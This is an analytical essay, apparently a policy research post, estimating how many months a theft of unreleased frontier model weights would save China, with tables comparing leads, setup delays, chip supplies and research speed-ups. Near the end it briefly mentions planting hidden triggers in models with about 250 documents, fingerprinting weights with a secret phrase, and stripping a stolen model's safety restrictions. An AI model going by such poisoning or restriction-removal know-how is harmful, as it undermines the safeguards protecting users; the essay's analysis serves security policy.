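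The closest published version of this calculation is in a ChinaTalk article, which estimates the lead but not the effect of a theft. The article adds two months to Epoch's seven, for a lead of about nine, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The table applies each interval to the same public gap of 6.5 months, with one month to steal the model and one to set it up.

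| Time in internal use | Months | Lead from completion | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, until partners had it | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ChinaTalk's estimate | 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Assumed above | 3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Mythos, until general release | 3.2 to 3.6 | 9.7 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 8.1 |

Three months is a reasonable figure for Mythos, but it is probably too high for an ordinary model, because Anthropic held Mythos back for an unusual reason. The starting date is also uncertain. The staff received an early version in February, and most of the results in the system card come from a later one, so a thief in March might have got a somewhat weaker model than the partners did in April.

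The Chinese interval could also be wrong. If Stamos's suspicion about private Chinese models is right and those models stay secret for two months, the lead would be 7.5 months instead of 9.5.

### Does a longer wait mean a longer lead?

American companies may well wait longer to release models in future. Axios' *Global AI wars* suggests they may be wary of showing their best models after the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone. By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

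Each extra month of waiting before release adds a month to L only if Chinese developers need the American release to catch up. If they build their models from their own chips and ideas, their finish date doesn't depend on when Anthropic releases anything, so a longer wait shrinks the public gap and leaves L unchanged.

Suppose a company starts holding its models for six months before release instead of three. If the rival works independently, L stays at 9.5 months, the public gap falls to 3.5, and an early theft still saves 7.5. If the rival starts work when the model is released, the public gap stays at 6.5 months, L grows to 12.5, and the same theft saves 10.5.

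Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Donald Trump's first administration, is firmly on the second side. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) points out that the best Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025. He thinks a regular cycle of distilling an American model and releasing a Chinese one explains this better than independent innovation does. He may be right, but a steady ratio between the two countries' computing power could also produce a steady lag.

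The ChinaTalk piece takes a middle view. It argues that if American companies held their models for an extra six months, the Chinese would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. It expects such delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. On this account, stealing an unreleased model saves more time the longer its release is delayed, though each month of delay may add less than a full month to the saving.

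There is a limit, because the rival doesn't need to learn from that particular model. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic holds a model back for eight months but OpenAI or Google releases an equally good one after three, Chinese developers can start distilling that one then. So h is the wait until any American company releases a model that good.

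### The defenders' head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that software makers could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, not to preserve a general lead over China. A theft can ruin that plan even if it does little for China's position in AI.

If L is again 9.5 months, counted from 24 February, then without a theft China would have an equal model in early December, and the partners would have had about eight months to make repairs. If a thief copied the model on 24 March and had it running on 24 April, the partners would have had 17 days. Those lost months seem to matter. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

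The loss depends on when the theft happens as well as on the size of the lead. A flaw that the partners have already fixed is useless to the thief, so a theft in the first weeks does much more damage than one in the sixth month.

### What the policy texts put a number on

The Cipher Brief piece makes the largest claim for theft: it could bring China "long-term technological parity" with the United States. The piece puts China's lag at 7 to 10 months. If that lag is measured between releases, and the stolen model would have stayed in-house for three months, the theft saves China 8 to 11 months on that model. Lasting parity would require either a stolen model that speeds up Chinese research or repeated thefts.

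There is some evidence about the research part for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. With a model that did cross it, a thief with chips like Anthropic's would gain an extra 7.5 months' worth of progress from 7.5 months of use. The gain from Mythos Preview should be smaller, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

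The Cipher Brief piece also predicts that Chinese companies will distil a stolen internal model into smaller, cheaper ones and so get around American chip controls. The smaller models would be easier to serve to many users but would probably lose some of the original's ability.

Mahmood's figure in months concerns distillation, without which he writes that the American lead might be far larger than seven months. For stolen weights he gives a dollar figure, up to $400 million for a single large training run in 2024. His proven case of espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. Ding took documents rather than a model, so his case shows that China's AI sector offers a market for American secrets but is little evidence of what a set of weights would be worth.

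Mahmood also worries that Beijing might nationalise its AI industry. He cites an estimate that Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much computing power as Google, spread over dozens of companies and universities. Pooling it would help with the weakest part of a theft, having enough chips to do research with the stolen model. Researchers in a merged programme could also tell spies which secrets to steal.

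A week after Mahmood's paper, Helen Toner came closest to saying how much time the theft itself would save. She leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that a thief gets a model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the "months of research time" and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into building it.

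These are the months the developer spent on the work, not the months a rival would save. Toner's phrase is accurate enough for her purpose, which was to explain why weights are the most important thing to protect.

She also told the senators that Chinese scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rests only on theft. She also proposed that companies share data on how they use AI internally, including unreleased models, and on how far they have automated their own research. Governments could then replace the assumed three months with real figures.

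The largest figures come from Anthropic's May paper, but they don't concern stolen weights. Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. The company puts the present lead at "at least several months". Its recommendations cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but not the security of weights.

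This gap is surprising because the policy would make weights a better target. With a two-month delay, a theft would save 10 to 22 months of a 12-to-24-month lead. The paper predicts that a government that controls a new model would put the model's military abilities to use within weeks, which suggests that a thief would also need little setup time, at least for a narrow task. The 12-to-24-month figure is Anthropic's forecast of what its preferred policy would achieve, and the company has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

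### The letters from Congress

At the end of April, a group of senators wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and asked for answers by 20 May. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, a question quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

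Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that the United States could instantly lose its AI lead if one advanced model were stolen.

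Khanna gives no number of months. His keystroke remark describes how quickly someone could copy the file, so at most it is relevant to x. It leaves out the setup time, the size of the lead, and whether China could keep up afterwards. If he means that the whole lead would disappear permanently, he needs Aschenbrenner's premises about automated research, which do not appear in the passages Reuters quotes.

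Khanna treats theft by a non-state group as a separate danger that could threaten all of humanity. He represents Silicon Valley, where several of these AI companies are based, but he told Reuters that the public cannot trust the billionaires who run them.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The data Khanna wants would be more useful than his warning, because a dated list of attempts would show how soon after a model is completed spies try to steal it. Outsiders know less about that delay than about any other part of the months-saved formula.

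### Building an equal model is a different claim

Some of the figures in months that appear in press reports are forecasts of when China will build a model as good as Mythos Preview. China is expected to do so "within months", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This is a forecast of L, or what remains of it, without theft. The sooner China can build such a model itself, the less time it saves by stealing one.

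If China is three months from an equal model and needs two months to steal and set up the American one, the theft saves one month. An official who believes China will very soon have its own equivalent of Mythos has good reason to fix software quickly, but less reason to think a theft would change much.

*Global AI wars*, an Axios article, quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The warning was about how soon frontier AI would be able to cripple governments and businesses. A few lines later, the article says that China is "stealing America's best work", by which it means distillation, and calls this a cheap shortcut to years of expensive research. A hurried reader could combine the two passages and conclude that intelligence agencies expect theft to save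 China years, or to happen within months, but the article supports neither claim.

### Amodei on the time a lead buys

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also called for stronger protection against model theft, so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States.

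The year or two refers to time for safety research, not to what a thief would gain. As in Aschenbrenner's argument about a pause, the lead limits how much of that time the United States could take alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei accepts this. A theft with a two-month delay would cut the time available for a slowdown from 9.5 months to two. A slowdown of a year or two would need either a much longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

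Amodei gives the most recent estimate of the lead in his second essay, of 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker, he writes that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Subtracting two months would leave a saving of four to 10 months from a theft, though Amodei does not make that calculation. Because he writes "rarely more than", his range is an upper limit. He was also arguing that Anthropic's latest delay was "very substantial", and a delay looks larger next to a short lead.

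Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

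Whether the six-week delay is worthwhile depends on the chance of theft. Suppose the delay cuts L from 9.5 months to 8.1, and a theft would leave a gap of two months in either case. If the chance of theft was 50% before, the improved security has to bring it below about 39% to increase the expected lead. If the chance was already below about 19%, even perfect security would leave the expected lead shorter than it would have been without the delay. This calculation covers only one model, and better security should protect later ones too. Smaller research projects have also continued during the delay, so the time lost is probably less than the full six weeks.

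Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. But the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month, for the same security reason, in its October filing for a stock market listing. The blog's author accepts that there was a real delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, so it had reason both to look responsible to the public and to avoid alarming its investors.

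For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, but a thief would not have to wait. If a thief has the model running two months after training ends, the American company has a head start of about a month and a half under the 14-day rule and none under a 60-day rule. Under a 90-day rule, the thief could begin using the model for research a month before the company that built it.

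## Why the estimates differ: the same theft under different assumptions

Most writers on stolen weights agree that a theft would help China. To estimate how many months it would save, they have to assume how far behind China is, how soon it could use the model, how many chips it could spare, and whether the model would speed up its research. Hardly anyone states all four, so two claims that seem to conflict may describe the same theft under different assumptions.

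Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China had only limited motives to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because leading models had become useful for hacking. Banerjee doubts that most thieves would gain much, though he calls his blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, hastily written.

A dash in the table means the claim gives no value. Where a source gives a lead but no delay, the implied saving assumes a delay of two months between the model's completion and the thief's use of it.

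| Source | What it states | Lead in months | Delay before use | Chips | Does AI speed up research? | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Running a stolen model costs far less than training one | – | – | Enough to run the model | – | None |
| Aschenbrenner | The whole lead would vanish | 12 to 24 | 1 to 2 months would remain | China can build enough | Yes, tenfold | 10 to 23, implied |
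| *AI 2027* | China goes from six months behind to two | 6 | About 2 months | Half the leader's | Yes, threefold at the time of the theft | 4, implied |
| Greenblatt | The two sides would be roughly equal apart from chips and skill in using AI | – | – | The main difference left | Yes | None |
| Harris and Harris | There is no lead to lose until the labs are secure | – | – | – | – | None |
| The Cipher Brief | Theft could bring long-term parity | 7 to 10 | – | Smaller distilled models need fewer | Yes | 8 to 11, implied, if the model stays in-house for three months |
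| Lohn | China has to steal a restricted model to learn what it can do | About 6 | – | – | – | 4, implied |
| Toner | A thief skips months of research time | – | – | – | – | None |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Stolen methods could compress years of progress | – | – | Needed to use a stolen method | – | None |
| Khanna | The lead could disappear instantly | – | Zero | – | – | None |
| Banerjee | Little gain, except from some unreleased models | 2, if open models are that close | – | Too few to sell the model at a profit | For some unreleased models | 0, implied |

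None of these sources states a number of months saved. Five give enough information to calculate one, and the results range from zero to 23 months.

### The lead and the delay

The months-saved formula subtracts the delay from the lead. If the delay is held at two months, the theft saves four months when the lead is six months, seven when it is nine, and 22 when it is 24. Sacks put the lead for 2026 at six to nine months. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about 24 months, and Anthropic thinks the United States could have one that long by 2028.

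| Delay from completion to use | Saved if the lead is 6 months | Saved if the lead is 9 months | Saved if the lead is 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| 1 month | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 months | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 4 months | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 | 18 |

If the delay is between half a month and four months, the saving ranges from 2 months (a short lead and a slow thief) to 23.5 months (a long lead and a fast thief). Differences in the lead account for 18 months of that 21.5-month spread, or 84%, and differences in the delay account for the other 3.5.

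Most of that spread comes from the 24-month lead, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI found no gap longer than 14 months between 2023 and 2025. If the lead is between six and nine months, varying it within that range changes the saving by three months, while varying the delay changes the saving by 3.5 months. Within that range, how fast China could steal a model and set it up matters slightly more than exactly how far behind it is, yet analysts have put far more work into measuring the lead.

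Disagreement about how much the stolen model would speed up research is harder to express in months saved. With a six-month lead and a two-month delay, the thief has four months to use a model it could not yet have built. By the formula in the AI 2027 section, a research multiplier of 1.5 would add at most one month of ordinary progress in that time, a multiplier of 3 at most four, and a multiplier of 10 at most 18. These are months of progress, not calendar time, so they can't be added to the four months saved.

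### How many chips China has

All these figures assume China has enough chips to use what it steals. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's supply. Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million of these abroad. The rest are Chinese-made chips (0.90 million), legal imports (0.46 million) and smuggled chips (0.45 million).

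In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI models need for training and use. He also arrived at 2.8 million, and the two authors compared results only after they had finished. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The smuggled share is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

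A state that wants to keep its theft secret would probably not load a stolen American model onto chips rented from foreign companies. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million.

But the count understates how useful some of China's chips are. Before April 2025 China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so the 1.5 million count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters more for running a finished model than for training a new one. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a model to users. China is therefore better equipped to run a stolen model than to train its successor.

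The American advantage also depends on what one compares. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022, and found 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that many are less powerful models. It also reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

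80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, more than double Epoch's ratio. The Institute for Progress also uses a multiple of 16, but to compare the two countries' leading labs, which probably explains the difference. The larger ratio would apply if a single Chinese company stole the weights, while the smaller one would be more accurate if Beijing pooled the country's chips, as in AI 2027.

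China cannot quickly make up the shortage with domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### What a tenth of the chips could run

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, its ratio falls between those two, and *AI 2027* provides figures for a worked example. In June 2027, its leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of an AI that writes and tests code and another 25% to run experiments.

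Suppose the rival steals that model and runs it just as efficiently on its own chips. If the rival also sets aside 6% of its computing power, it can run 25,000 copies. It would need 60% to run all 250,000.

| Rival's chips as a share of the leader's | Copies it can run on 6% of its chips | Share of its chips needed for 250,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One half (the Chinese project in AI 2027) | 125,000 | 12% |
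| One seventh (Epoch's ratio between countries) | about 35,000 | 43% |
| One tenth | 25,000 | 60% |
| One sixteenth (the ratio between labs) | about 16,000 | 96% |

Twenty-five thousand tireless programmers is still a large workforce, so the rival would be limited more by the computing power it has for experiments. If the leader has 100 units of computing power, it uses 25 for experiments. The rival has only 10 units in total. If it uses 6 to run as many copies as the leader, it has at most 4 left for experiments, even if it trains nothing new and serves no customers. Its AI researchers could therefore do less than a sixth as many experiments as the leader's.

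The example uses a fictional company's figures, and a real model might need many more chips per copy. That would lower the number of copies but not the ratios between the two sides. The example also shows how much the four-month figure in AI 2027 depends on the assumption that the thief has half the leader's chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would presumably fall behind again much faster.

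### Which uses need many chips

A small team of hackers needs very few chips to run a stolen model. The recommended setup for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, starts at 64 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so a setup of that size would take up less than 0.1% of it. A model that needed ten times as many chips would take up less than 1%.

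Lohn describes an attack in which Chinese hackers used about twenty AI models together, each with its own job, against real targets. Their tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. Attacking thousands of targets at once would take more computing power, though still far less than running a popular chatbot. Lohn considers testing a stolen model's abilities reason enough to steal one, and that needs little more than a single installation.

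A stolen model would be hardest to use in a public product. 80,000 Hours reports that the chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has about 380 million monthly users. To serve them a stolen model, ByteDance would have to take chips from its current models, and a larger model would need more chips for each answer. A public launch would also expose the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into a suspicious product to see whether it was running the stolen weights.

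Research falls between the two if it is done by a few hundred engineers with AI assistants, and close to the top if done by tens of thousands of automated researchers with experiments to run.

The months-saved formula can account for these differences because the setup time, y, varies with the use. In the table below, the lead is six months and the theft happens one month after completion. The setup times are illustrative.

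| Use of the stolen model | Chips needed | Setup time | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by a small team | A few servers | 2 weeks | 4.5 |
| Tens of thousands of automated researchers | A large share of one company's supply | 2 months | 3 |
| A chatbot for hundreds of millions of people | More than the company can spare | 5 months or more | 0 |

An official who worries about hacking and an economist who worries about market share could therefore agree on the lead and still give estimates for the same theft that differ by more than four months.

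The thief would have to rely on chips it already has. According to Epoch AI, the Horinger site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. That growth took 14 months, more than twice a six-month lead, so a data centre China began building after a theft would open too late to help with the stolen model.

Chinese-made chips could add to the delay. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Engineers might need extra weeks to make an American model run well on them. If the American lead is six months and the theft would otherwise save four, two extra months of setup would halve the saving. China could avoid much of this delay by using its Nvidia chips first.

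Distrust could also slow a careful government down. Lohn notes that researchers have used as few as 250 documents to plant hidden triggers in models, and that Beijing is acutely aware that AI systems may carry their makers' intentions. He is explaining China's wariness of foreign AI in general, but the same concern applies to a stolen model. An intelligence service might test one for weeks before using it for anything sensitive, while a hacking team with disposable computers could start at once.

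### How fast a stolen model goes out of date

A stolen model loses its value in two stages. First, the leader or another American company releases a better model. Later, the rival finishes its own equivalent of the stolen model, and the copy no longer saves it any time.

The first stage is short. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored about 147. GPT-5 followed on 7 August with 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November with 154. Leaving aside improvements of less than a point, o3 led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, between three and four months each.

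If a rival had a stolen copy of o3 running two months after its release, the copy would have matched the best public models for about 1.7 months. For GPT-5, the figure would have been 1.4 months. If the rival needed six months from each model's release to match it independently, the theft would have saved four months in both cases. For more than half of that time, the stolen model would have been behind the best public models but still better than anything the rival could build.

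The leader's capacity to run its newest models also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate it grows by about two thirds in four months, while a rival that could not get more chips would be running an ageing model on a fixed supply.

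To stay two months behind the frontier, a thief would have to steal a new model each time the old one was overtaken. At the pace of 2025, that means three or four successful thefts a year. Banerjee says attackers might get only one chance, because a theft would lead companies to tighten their defences. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances, because security is hard.

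A stolen copy also loses its special value once anyone can download an equally good open-weight model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading lab jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did and catch up. SemiAnalysis finds that with each generation, open models have taken half as long to match the first closed model of its kind.

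If catching up took eight months in one generation, it would take four in the next and two in the one after. With a two-month delay, the savings from theft would be six months, two months and zero. But a few generations are weak evidence for a forecast, and the lead across dozens of tests was still about six and a half months in late 2026. Still, the cycles suggest that the best time to steal is just after a breakthrough, before rivals understand it.

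Saving even a few months can have lasting effects. Lohn explains that organisations often install security updates late because they cannot easily shut their systems down or fear an update will crash them. A state that broke into such systems during its four months could keep its access after the model itself was obsolete. It would also keep the research it had done with the model, but it could lose customers as soon as a better product appeared.

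### The argument that weights are hardly worth stealing

Banerjee gives several reasons why stolen weights may be worth little. He thinks Russia, his example of a thief, has too few chips to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price. If the stolen model was better than anything on sale, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. The weights also reveal the design of the network but little about how the developer trained it. If open models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer has little reason to pay for a stolen one.

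The argument about selling access is sound for Russia but weaker for China, which has large AI companies and several times more chips than a small competitor could get. China may not need to make a profit either. Lohn thinks that China, unlike the United States, is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. A stolen model could help with that, though China would still face a shortage of chips and the risk of exposure.

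His premise about open models probably understates the time a thief would save. Epoch AI puts the gap at four to six months for early 2026. With a two-month delay, the theft would then save two to four months instead of none.

Banerjee makes two exceptions. A thief could remove the model's safety restrictions and use it for surveillance or weapons development, which doesn't depend on having many chips or selling anything. An unreleased model could also be valuable if it greatly speeds up AI research. In his example, stealing a model that makes research five times faster would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader.

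The second exception answers his doubts about research insights, because a model that can do research is useful even if nobody learns how its developer trained it. But "leapfrog" overstates the thief's gain, because the owner has the same fivefold help, started using it earlier, and has more chips for experiments. If both sides work at full speed, the thief ends up closer to the owner than without the theft, but still behind.

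The thief could overtake the owner if the owner delayed its own work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before capability research would use up only part of a two-month head start. The six-month pause in Aschenbrenner's example would use up all of it, and the thief could pull ahead even with fewer chips if it caught up before the pause ended.
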